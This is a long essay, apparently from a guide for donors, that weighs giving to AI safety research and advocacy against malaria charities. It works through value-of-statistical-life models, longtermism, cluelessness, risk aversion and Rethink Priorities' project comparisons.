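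Wide use of safety research doesn't necessarily make AI safer. The most widely used example is a method for training AI systems on human preferences, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. People compare two of a system's attempts at a task, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Nearly every major chatbot later used some form of this method, which made the systems more helpful and less likely to produce abuse. It also made them much easier to sell, so it may have sped up the race to build more powerful ones. Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, has argued that companies would soon have found the method anyway. In September 2026, he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

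Policy research produces proposals, such as rules for testing a model before release. The best evidence that it worked is a law or official standard that adopts the proposal, especially if officials weren't already planning one. Political advocacy aims to win votes, and an analyst can estimate its value as for climate lobbying. Suppose a law would lower the risk by 0.1 points, and a group spends $5 million to raise its chance of passing by one point. That lowers the risk by 0.001 points in expectation, so $1 billion spent at the same rate would lower it by 0.2 points, about 80 times the bar. If the law would lower the risk by only 0.001 points and the same $5 million raises its chance of passing by a tenth of a point, the result is a thousand times smaller, well below the bar.

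Real laws don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024, then signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Several advocacy groups had pushed for it, but Anthropic also supported it, and a panel of experts appointed by the governor had recommended similar measures. No group can show how much it contributed to the law's passage or how much the law lowers the risk.

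Advocates of slowing AI down can point out that the institute's forecast puts the risk by 2100 eight percentage points higher after rapid progress than after slow progress. If a $1 billion campaign shifted one percentage point of probability from the rapid scenario to the slow one, it would lower the risk by 0.08 points, more than three times the bar for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. But the forecast compares worlds that may differ in many ways, and a law that slows progress may not have the same effect as AI turning out to be hard to develop. Slower progress would also delay any cures and inventions that AI might bring.

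AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should advance. When AI Impacts asked which speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The questions differ, so the results don't prove that opinion has changed, but they suggest that a campaign to slow AI has substantial support among the people who build it. More safety research is less divisive, and 72% of AI Impacts' respondents favoured it.

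Advocacy groups may need small donors more than research groups do. In the United States, charities whose donors can deduct their gifts may lobby only within limits and can't support candidates, and many foundations avoid political groups. Groups that are free to lobby must rely more on individuals, who can't deduct their gifts. This makes advocacy more neglected, but whether it is a better use of money than research depends on how likely it is to succeed and how likely it is to do harm.

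### Forecasting uptake

Before she gives, a donor can forecast whether anyone will act on a project's work, which is one of the steps between her gift and a lower risk. She first chooses an action that would take an outsider more effort than praise. For a group that builds testing tools, the action might be that an AI company or a government institute states in an official evaluation that it used them. For a campaign group, it might be that members of a parliament sign a public statement. She then sets a deadline and estimates the chance that the action happens by then, with her gift and without it.

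Suppose a new research group has a 40% chance of success without new money and a 60% chance with $1 million. An established group has an 80% chance without new money and an 82% chance with $200,000. The established group is more likely to succeed, but $1 million would raise the new group's chance by 20 percentage points, compared with 10 for the established group if it kept gaining at the same rate. Comparing funded projects with unfunded ones wouldn't show how much the money helped, because funders tend to choose projects that would have done well anyway.

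Such forecasts are useful because people can check them. If a forecaster gives 60% to many outcomes, about 60% of them should happen. But uptake is only a step towards safety. A group can also choose an easy target, and 20 signatures from backbenchers may matter less than one change in how a company tests its models. The method works best for comparing groups that aim at similar outcomes. A donor can't use it to judge whether any of those groups is a better choice than a malaria charity.

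### How a gift can backfire

The clearest danger is that money meant for safety speeds up AI. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a small non-profit, partly to gain influence over its safety work through a seat on its board. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, which set off a race between the largest technology companies. The grant may have made little difference to that, since Microsoft invested $1 billion two years later. But by the institute's figures, anything that made rapid progress one percentage point more likely would add 0.08 percentage points to the risk by 2100, which would cancel the benefit of a great deal of good research.

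Career choices carry the same danger. A programme that trains safety researchers also gives companies skilled engineers, some of whom will go on to make systems more powerful. People who have worked at the companies disagree about whether to stay. In Palisade's interviews, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly lowered the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

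Research can also do harm by giving false reassurance. If a test misses a dangerous ability, a company may release a model it would otherwise have held back. Advocacy can lead to a bad law that is hard to repeal, or provoke a stronger opponent. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched a network of political funds with more than $100 million to oppose strict rules on AI. A campaign that ties AI safety to one party could suffer if that party loses power, as climate policy did after the 2024 election.

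A donor can lower these risks by asking what a group would do differently if its work turned out to help the companies it worries about, and whether it has ever dropped a project for that reason. Companies already have good reason to pay for research that mainly makes models more useful, so it needs a better justification than research on detecting dangerous behaviour.

The donor's $8,000 would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 5 billion to do as much good as the same money given to a malaria charity. She can't check whether it would, but in her two free hours a week she can read what a few groups promised two years ago and find out whether anyone outside the field has acted on their work since.

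## What a whole society should spend on AI risk

A donor can save a life for about $5,000 through a malaria charity. Governments pay far more to protect their own citizens. They decide how much using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they will spend to prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

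Economists use surveys, or behaviour such as the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs, to estimate what people would pay to lower their risk of dying. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. At that value, a road barrier that prevents one death for $3 million is worth the money, although the same amount would prevent about 600 deaths from malaria.

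### Consumption against survival

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses this value to estimate how much a country should spend on AI risk. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and lowering a one-time risk of extinction. Each dollar spent on safety leaves less to enjoy now but makes it likelier that people will be alive later. They should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good through survival as it would through consumption, which gives this condition:

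s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, and δ is the risk itself. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is safety spending relative to consumption. The right side grows when the risk is larger or easier to reduce, or when people's remaining lives are worth more years of consumption.

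Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones assumes a 1% risk and an elasticity of at least 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999% or less. This gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which he treats as a lower bound on the share of GDP worth spending.

In the full model, the elasticity changes as spending grows. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that avertable part. Jones calculates the best level of spending for this case and several others.

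| Assumptions | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avertable part | 7.2 |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

In Jones's model, the best amount to spend can also be zero if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. He ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0 and 2%, varying the other assumptions as well. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

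### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The baseline result doesn't hold when we compare its costs and benefits in dollars. American GDP is about $85,000 a person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 to each person if a life is valued at $10 million.

The March 2025 version of the paper seems to count the full risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption lowers the best level of spending in the baseline to zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Justifying 15.8% of GDP would then require a risk of 10% instead of 1%. The median answer in AI Impacts' survey of researchers was 10%, though the question also covered outcomes in which people survive.

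Jones's simple lower bound has the same problem. The 1.8% is a share of one year's income, so over ten years it comes to 0.18% a year. In the chapter he published later in 2025, Jones repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered.

That claim may still be right, because the baseline uses a pessimistic estimate of how much risk spending can remove. It assumes that removing a quarter of the total risk would cost a year of American GDP, now about $31 trillion. The next table varies that price. It counts the cost of all ten years and keeps Jones's other assumptions, including the 1% risk.

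| Cost of removing half the avertable risk | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| $31 trillion (Jones's baseline) | 0 |
| $10 trillion | 1.2 |
| $1 trillion | 1.2 |
| $100 billion | 0.2 |

A budget of 1% of GDP is about right across a wide range of possible costs of AI safety. A country needs to spend less if safety is so cheap that a smaller budget buys most of it, and is better off spending nothing if safety costs more than it is worth.

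### A case that counts only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to judge safety rules. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assume this would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

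Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest official value, that benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year lowers the benefit to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if future generations count for nothing.

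Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving future generations out. A government that treated the loss of all future people as overwhelmingly bad would have to accept huge sacrifices, such as cuts to pensions and medical care, for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject this. They would still let governments count what citizens are willing to pay to help future generations. If each American gave $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year for shelters in which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

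Shulman and Thornley estimate that AI safety and governance would take no more than $10 billion of the $400 billion over the decade. Most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics. By their method, the AI spending is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of such a catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far larger sums because they calculate the most that humanity should be willing to pay to eliminate the risk entirely. In one example, AI takes over the economy and makes consumption grow by 30% a year, but there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone at the start. A planner acting for humanity would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate that risk. At that growth rate, the remaining 12.5% would match today's consumption within about eight years. If the chance of immediate extinction were 1%,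 with another 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would still give up about a quarter of consumption.

These results assume that people value extra wealth more than most studies suggest. Under Growiec and Prettner's preferred assumptions, the planner would build such an AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%.

The 87.5% is the most that would be worth paying for complete safety, which no one can currently provide. Even if a patient would pay $100,000 for a cure, that wouldn't justify giving the money to a laboratory that doesn't know how to find one.

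### How far to trust the models

None of these estimates rests on data about how much safety a dollar buys. Jones says only that his elasticity "seems plausible". Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is a reasonable guess, but the second table above shows how much depends on it.

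The value of a statistical life is also less reliable for large risks. Economists measure it for risks of about 1 in 10,000, and a 1% risk is a hundred times larger. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk can't necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid the large one. Jones partly allows for this by assuming that each further dollar of lost consumption reduces wellbeing more than the last.

But the usual figure may also be too low for extinction. A miner who accepts higher pay for dangerous work expects his children to outlive him, and extinction would kill them too. Growiec and Prettner make a similar point. They also ask readers to treat their results with caution, because their model assumes that people's willingness to shift consumption between years also shows how much extinction risk humanity would accept.

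It is also doubtful that anyone could spend this much money well. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). That would fund about 2 million researchers at $150,000 each, but 80,000 Hours counts only around 1,000 people working on AI alignment and control. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* fears that even $100 billion a year might do more harm than good, because many people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse.

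Shulman and Thornley expect the returns on safety spending to fall steeply, partly because safety measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total to 0.5%, but halving the other as well lowers it only to 0.25%.

Safety research could spend more on computing power than on salaries. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that starts by giving 5% of its computing power to safety research, 50% to building more capable systems and 45% to customers. In one scenario, shifting computing power from customers to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, while customers lose services equal to 11.5% of what they would have received during the dangerous period. A government could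 require this shift by law, and the customers' loss would not appear in its budget. The fall from 25% to 14% depends on the judgements about risk that Gan used to build the scenario.

### The same method for climate policy

In climate policy, the social cost of carbon serves the same purpose as the value of a statistical life. A government should keep cutting emissions until avoiding the next tonne costs as much as the damage that tonne would do.

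Suppose a country can avoid 500 million tonnes of emissions a year at $50 a tonne, another 500 million at $150 and a final 500 million at $300. The standard estimate is that each tonne does $195 of damage, so the country should pay for the first two groups, spending $100 billion to avoid $195 billion of damage. At Rethink Priorities' estimate of $1,600, it should pay for all three. If Ackva is right that the standard estimate is at least five times too high, each tonne does less than $40 of damage and the country should pay for none of them.

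Engineers can measure what it costs to replace a coal plant and how many tonnes of carbon dioxide that avoids, so the main uncertainty in climate policy is how much harm each tonne does. With AI, it is uncertain both how large the danger is and how much spending would reduce it. A government therefore has a stronger case for a large climate budget than for an equally large AI budget, though the AI budget might do more good.

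A fair comparison also has to count the same people on both sides. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration included harm to foreigners in its social cost of carbon. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States, which lowered the estimate from about $50 a tonne to less than $10. In their own calculation for catastrophes, Shulman and Thornley count only American deaths, which are fewer than 4% of the 5 billion. Comparing that calculation with a global social cost of carbon would make climate policy look better than it should.

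### Why a donor can't copy the government

A safety programme must save lives for less than about $10 million each to pass the government's test. A donor can save a life for $5,000 through a malaria charity, so the programme must do better than that to be the donor's best choice.

A programme can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. Suppose $10 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.01 percentage points. By Shulman and Thornley's method, the benefit to Americans is more than six times the cost, so the government should pay for it. The programme would save an expected 500,000 lives worldwide. The same $10 billion spent on malaria would save about 2 million, if the cost per life saved stayed the same at that scale. To match malaria, the programme would have to lower the risk by 0.04 percentage points, about 26 times the reduction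 it needs to pass the government's test.

Jones's baseline looks even worse to a donor. If $31 trillion would remove a quarter of a 1% risk, the first dollars would save lives worldwide for about $1 million each, so the donor's $8,000 would save less than a hundredth of a life. But Jones chose his curve to study spending on the scale of a whole economy, and on it the first billion dollars reduces the risk by almost the same amount as the second. In a field with few workers, early money may do far more good than the curve implies. The donor therefore needs her own estimate of what the next dollar does, because she can't get it from the best budget for a whole society.

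A government dividing its foreign aid budget faces the same choice as the donor, because it could also spend the money on bednets. It can more easily justify funding AI safety work from its defence or research budget, since that money wouldn't have gone to preventing malaria.

The same reasoning can make political advocacy a better use of donations than direct research. Suppose a $5 million campaign raises the chance that the government funds the $10 billion programme by one percentage point. In expectation, the campaign saves 5,000 people at $1,000 each, which makes it five times as cost-effective as donating to malaria charities. Taxpayers give up $100 million in expectation, which would otherwise have saved about ten lives at the $10 million per life that governments accept. If the campaign raises the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, each life costs $10,000, and donating to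 malaria charities is better.

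## How much future people and small probabilities should count

The comparison so far has mostly counted people alive today. Human extinction would also prevent all later generations from living, and longtermists argue that this loss is large enough to decide the choice between causes. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. On those assumptions, at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, about 1.2 million times as many as are alive now.

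Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill set out a fuller case in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). For a donor choosing between causes, the argument needs five premises:

1. A life matters equally whenever it takes place.
2. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive today, and their lives would on balance be good.
3. It is a loss if those people never live.
4. A gift made now can lower the chance of extinction, and the difference would last.
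5. The best gift is the one with the highest expected value, however small the probabilities.

Under the third premise, we multiply any reduction in extinction risk by Bostrom's number of lives. If only people alive today count, $1 billion spent on AI safety has to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 41,000 to match the 200,000 lives the same money could save from malaria. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a reduction of 1 in 50 billion is enough.

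Greaves and MacAskill use cautious figures for AI. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion could remove a hundredth of it, or 0.001 percentage points. That reduction is less than half of what a donor who counts only people alive today would require. But with their main estimate of 10²⁴ future people, every $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. With their lowest estimate, 10¹⁴, it does as much good as saving 100 lives. No plausible error in the price of a bednet is large enough to change the comparison, so critics dispute the premises.

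### If the danger never passes

David Thorstad, whose doubts about power-seeking AI came up earlier, argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that a high risk of extinction makes preventing extinction less valuable than it seems. Suppose humanity faces the same risk, r, in every century, and each century it survives is worth the same. If people survive this century, they have a chance of 1 − r of surviving the next one too, (1 − r)² of surviving the one after that, and so on. The expected number of centuries, counting this one, is

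1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

If the risk is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five more centuries in expectation. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point raises the chance of getting those five centuries by 0.01, so it is worth 0.05 of a century. Removing this century's whole 20% would be worth one century. Removing the whole risk would also be worth one century if it were 2%. A higher risk means there is more to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel because, for a risk of r per century, r × 1/r is always 1.

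The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils". On this view, which Toby Ord defends in *The Precipice*, the risk is high now because our technology has advanced faster than our ability to control it, and the risk will fall once we have learned to manage the danger. If it falls permanently to 0.1% per century after this century, surviving until then gives us an expected 1,000 more centuries, and reducing this century's risk by one percentage point adds an expected ten centuries.

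The table shows how this changes the bar for $1 billion of AI safety work. It assumes that 10 billion people live in each century the world survives. It also compares years of life instead of lives, which puts the bar at about 1 in 27,000 when only people alive today are counted.

| Risk in every later century | One point less risk now is worth | Reduction per $1 billion that matches malaria work |
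|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 centuries | 1 in 400,000 |
| 1% | 1 century | 1 in 8 million |
| 0.1% | 10 centuries | 1 in 80 million |

Even with a permanent risk of 20%, counting future people lowers the bar for work on preventing extinction about fifteenfold. Thorstad's argument therefore removes the astronomical multiplier but still leaves this work a useful advantage.

The time of perils also has to be short. Reducing the risk now by one percentage point is worth about 1.4 centuries if the risk stays at 20% for ten centuries before falling to 0.1%, but only about 0.2 centuries if it stays at 20% for twenty. Thorstad doubts the reasons people give for expecting a fast and lasting fall. Settlements on other planets, for example, would protect humanity from an asteroid better than from a hostile AI. Longtermists hope that a safe and very capable AI would remove most other dangers, but this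 hasn't been tested.

Even a small chance of a time of perils can greatly increase the value of reducing risk. If a donor gives it a 10% chance and otherwise expects a constant 20% risk per century, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about one century, roughly 20 times its value under constant risk. At a 1% chance, the same reduction is worth about 0.15 of a century, or three times its value under constant risk. Thorstad's formula is sound, but few people can be sure enough about the coming centuries to rule out a time of perils.

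Growth in value widens the range further. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes a model by her colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán at the research group Rethink Priorities. The model combines several paths for the risk with several for how much value each period holds, and nobody can test which of these paths is right. If the time of perils ends and value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space, the future holds 110 million times as much value as it does with constant risk and no growth.

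### Effects that wash out

Preventing human extinction once may make no lasting difference. Another disaster might destroy humanity later, or a new civilisation might have arisen on Earth if humanity had died out. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney assumes that such events have the same chance of happening every year. If that chance is 1%, the effect of preventing extinction lasts 100 years on average and has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. If it is 0.1%, the effect lasts 1,000 years on average.

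Tarsney compares spending $1 million on lowering extinction risk with spending $1 million to buy 10,000 years of healthy life now. He assumes, very cautiously, that the first million lowers the risk by 2 in 100 trillion. If civilisation stays about its present size, reducing extinction risk does more good only if the yearly chance of an event that would cancel the benefit is below roughly 1 in 80 million. If civilisation spreads through space and grows with the cube of time, a chance below about 1 in 7,000 is enough.

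Much of this depends on what the first million achieves. On Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.001 points per $1 billion, that million would lower the risk 500,000 times as much. The threshold for a civilisation of today's size would then rise to about 0.6% a year, so a donor could expect the difference to last less than 200 years and still prefer AI safety work. Washing out is therefore a serious objection to arguments that need a future of millions of years, but a weaker one to those that need only a few generations.

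Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds up well for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny chances of enormous payoffs, but much less well for everyone else.

### People who may never exist

The third premise is that it is a loss if future people never live. This is a question in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, so a happy life that never begins is a loss equal to the wellbeing it would have contained. On this view, 10¹⁶ missing lives are an immense loss.

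Many people find that hard to accept. A couple who decide against having a child have deprived nobody, even if the child would have been happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about creating happy people. On his view, extinction is terrible because it kills 8.2 billion people, and the loss is no greater because later generations are never born. The bar for $1 billion of AI safety work then returns to a 1 in 41,000 cut in the chance of extinction, or 1 in 27,000 if we count years of life instead of lives.

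Neutrality has its own problems. John Broome describes one in *Weighing Lives* (2004), where he compares a world without a certain child, a world where the child lives fairly well, and a world where the same child lives very well. If adding the child makes a world neither better nor worse, both worlds with the child are exactly as good as the world without, and so as good as each other, yet the child is plainly better off in one of them. A defender of neutrality can answer that the worlds with and without the child are incommensurable, in Raz's sense, rather than equal. A second problem is that almost everyone thinks it wrong to create a child who would only suffer, and it is hard to explain why misery should count against creating someone if happiness doesn't count in favour.

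The total view leads to a conclusion that many philosophers find just as hard to accept. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit pointed out that, on this view, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than 10 billion people with excellent lives. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. No theory avoids every such problem, so a donor can reasonably accept or reject the third premise.

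Giving possible people less weight than existing people changes the comparison less than one might expect. If she gives each possible person a thousandth of an existing person's weight, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives still count for over 1,000 times today's population. Doubt about whether the future will be good can change the comparison more. If the future is 55% likely to be good and 45% likely to be equally bad, its expected value is nine-tenths lower than if it were certain to be good, and at even odds it is zero. Factory farming, wars and the possibility of permanent tyranny all give some reason for that doubt.

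On some views, creating people has no value in itself, but the welfare of whoever will exist anyway still matters. A cooler climate in 2150 would benefit the people alive then, and so would preventing a permanent AI dictatorship. These views weaken the case for preventing extinction but leave much of the case for climate policy intact. They also favour AI work that would improve a future in which people survive.

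### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Suppose $5 million could either save 1,000 people for certain or buy a 1 in a trillion chance of saving 10¹⁶. The gamble saves 10,000 people in expectation, so expected value favours it, although it would almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, for any certain good and any probability above zero, a large enough prize makes the gamble better. In Bostrom's story "Pascal's mugging", an unarmed mugger offers a fantastic reward for a wallet and keeps raising it until the calculation favours handing the wallet over.

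It seems sensible to ignore such offers, but it is hard to say at what point to start. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Someone who can save 1,000 people for certain is offered a 1% lower probability of saving ten times as many, and then the same trade again and again. Each trade looks excellent, but after about 2,750 of them the probability is down to 1 in a trillion. Anyone who refuses the final gamble has to refuse at least one of the trades, or accept that a series of improvements can lead to something worse.

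This problem affects some arguments for AI safety more than others. If $1 billion lowers the risk by only 1 in 50 billion, the case for spending it depends entirely on the huge number of future lives, and a donor who distrusts fanaticism has good reason to reject it. But most estimates of AI risk are between 0.1% and 10%, and a whole field of researchers might remove a noticeable part of that. Her own $8,000 pays for a tiny part of the work, so it would have to change the outcome with a probability of only about 1 in 5 billion. People fasten their seat belts for a ten-mile drive although the chance of dying on it is only about 1 in 10 million. If every contributor ignored small chances, nobody would fund projects that need many contributors.

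### Aversion to risk

A person can take small chances seriously and still prefer safer bets. Suppose a donor can either save ten people for certain or take a 2% chance of saving 1,000, which has an expected value of 20 lives. Under the theory in the philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013), a rational person may give the chance of a better outcome less weight than its probability. If the donor squares the probability, the gamble counts as only 0.4 lives (1,000 × 0.02²), so she saves the ten.

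Rethink Priorities distinguishes three kinds of aversion, which can lead the same donor to different causes. Someone averse to making no difference, or to doing harm, dislikes long shots and so tends to favour bednets. Someone averse to the worst states of the world wants protection against catastrophe, whoever provides it. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 90%, and this donor weights survival by the square of its probability. Increasing the chance to 91% then raises the weight from 0.81 to about 0.828. That gain of 0.018, instead of 0.01, makes lowering the risk of extinction count for nearly twice as much as it would for a donor who uses the plain probability.

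Even this second attitude doesn't always favour survival. In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (2024), Richard Pettigrew points out that a long future full of misery would be worse than extinction. A donor who gives enough extra weight to the worst outcomes might therefore see survival as the greater danger. He presents this as a challenge to longtermists who accept such risk aversion, and few people would act on it.

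The third kind, ambiguity aversion, is a dislike of unknown probabilities. Suppose $1 billion lowers the risk by between 0 and 0.01 percentage points, and nobody knows where in that range the true figure lies. A donor who gives three-quarters of the weight to the bottom of the range and the rest to the top would count the effect as 0.0025 points, just enough to match bednets for people alive today. Buchak's *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that ambiguity aversion and ordinary risk aversion can each justify dividing money between charities.

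Animals are harder to account for because it is uncertain whether some of them feel anything. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* reports that one kind of risk aversion makes people more inclined to help insects, which are numerous but may not be sentient, while two other kinds make them less inclined.

### Cluelessness

Every gift has effects that nobody can foresee. A child saved from malaria may found a company, have ten grandchildren or start a war. Suppose a gift saves two people now, and its later effects will either save a million lives or cause a million deaths. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out, and the expected result is a gain of two lives. If the harmful one is more likely by just 4 in a million, the expected result is a loss of two lives.

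In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves argues that some of these cases are not a problem. Helping someone across a road may change who is born in the next century, but the helper has no more reason to expect a bad result than a good one. Cases are difficult when there are real reasons on both sides and no principled way to weigh them. Bednets may raise or lower population growth, and a larger population may be good or bad. AI safety research may prevent a disaster or help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

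One response is to set the distant effects aside and choose by the effects one can predict. This usually favors charity that helps people now and work that averts disasters in the next few decades. Critics object that the ignored effects may be much larger than the counted ones, and that they matter even if a donor can't predict them. Still, a person who can't say whether the distant effects are good or bad has no better basis for choosing. Cluelessness also weakens the case for longtermism more than the case for helping people now, because longtermism relies on the distant effects.

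### Twelve ways to spend $100 million

Laura Duffy tested several of these disagreements in a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities. Her model counts people over the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until the grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren of today's young adults die. It assumes the population and quality of life stay about the same or rise slightly. It gives no value to anything after that period, so it doesn't use Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives.

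Twelve hypothetical projects each spend $100 million on lowering existential risk. They differ in the chance of having any effect, the chance that an effect is good, and how much a success lowers the risk. A project can also raise the risk, but by no more than a success would lower it. The risk figures below are in percentage points per $1 billion.

| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Risk removed by a success | Expected reduction | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
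|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.005–0.05 | 0.002 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 0.01–0.1 | 0.003 | 47 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.005–0.05 | 0.008 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.005–0.05 | 0.016 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 0.01–0.1 | 0.015 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 0.01–0.1 | 0.032 | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 0.05–0.15 | 0.072 | 844 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 0.05–0.15 | 0.035 | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–1.5 | 0.069 | 806 |
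| 10 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–1.5 | 0.72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 5–10 | 5.67 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 5–10 | 0.55 | 6,320 |

Bednets from the Against Malaria Foundation avert 19 DALYs per $1,000 in the same model. Project 1 does slightly worse, projects 4 and 5 about ten times better and project 7 about 44 times better. To match bednets, a project needs an expected reduction of roughly 0.002 points per $1 billion, a little below the threshold for people alive today. Duffy considers the first two projects the most plausible and the last three implausible, but her ratings only count the favourable assumptions each project requires. According to Clatterbuck, existential-risk researchers typically expect an effective project to remove between 0.001 and 0.1 points per $1 billion, which ranges from worse than bednets to many times better.

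The animal projects are campaigns to free hens from cages, a hypothetical programme to reduce harmful ammonia in shrimp farms, and equipment to stun shrimp before slaughter. Their results depend on each animal's welfare range, which is how intensely it can feel pleasure or pain compared with a human. With welfare ranges based on Rethink Priorities' research, the hen campaigns avert the equivalent of 1,132 DALYs per $1,000, the ammonia programme 1,471 and the stunning equipment 38. With much lower welfare ranges, the figures fall to 73, 18.5 and 0.5. At the higher values, the hen campaigns are more cost-effective than all nine of the existential-risk projects that Duffy does not call implausible.

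Risk aversion changes the order again. The next table gives each option's value as a multiple of the value of bednets. The multiples are approximate because they come from the model's rounded scores. "Harmful" means that a donor with that attitude to risk would rather not fund the project.

| Option | No risk aversion | Averse to making no difference | Strongly averse to unknown probabilities | Averse to the worst outcomes |
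|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1: unlikely to work, may backfire | 0.7 | Harmful | Harmful | 0.1 |
| Project 4: reliable, modest effect | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Project 5: likely to have an effect, may backfire | 10 | Harmful | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Project 7: reliable, larger effect | 44 | 6 | 40 | 6 |
| Project 9: unlikely to work, large effect | 42 | Harmful | Harmful | 6 |
| Hen campaigns, higher welfare ranges | 59 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
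| Hen campaigns, low welfare ranges | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |

Projects 7 and 9 lower the risk by almost the same amount in expectation, but a donor who dislikes failure would fund only project 7. For such a donor, a group's record and its chance of causing harm matter more than the size of the catastrophe. AI safety does better in the third column than in the second because a project gets credit there for changing the probability of a catastrophe, whereas in the second it gets credit only if it prevents one.

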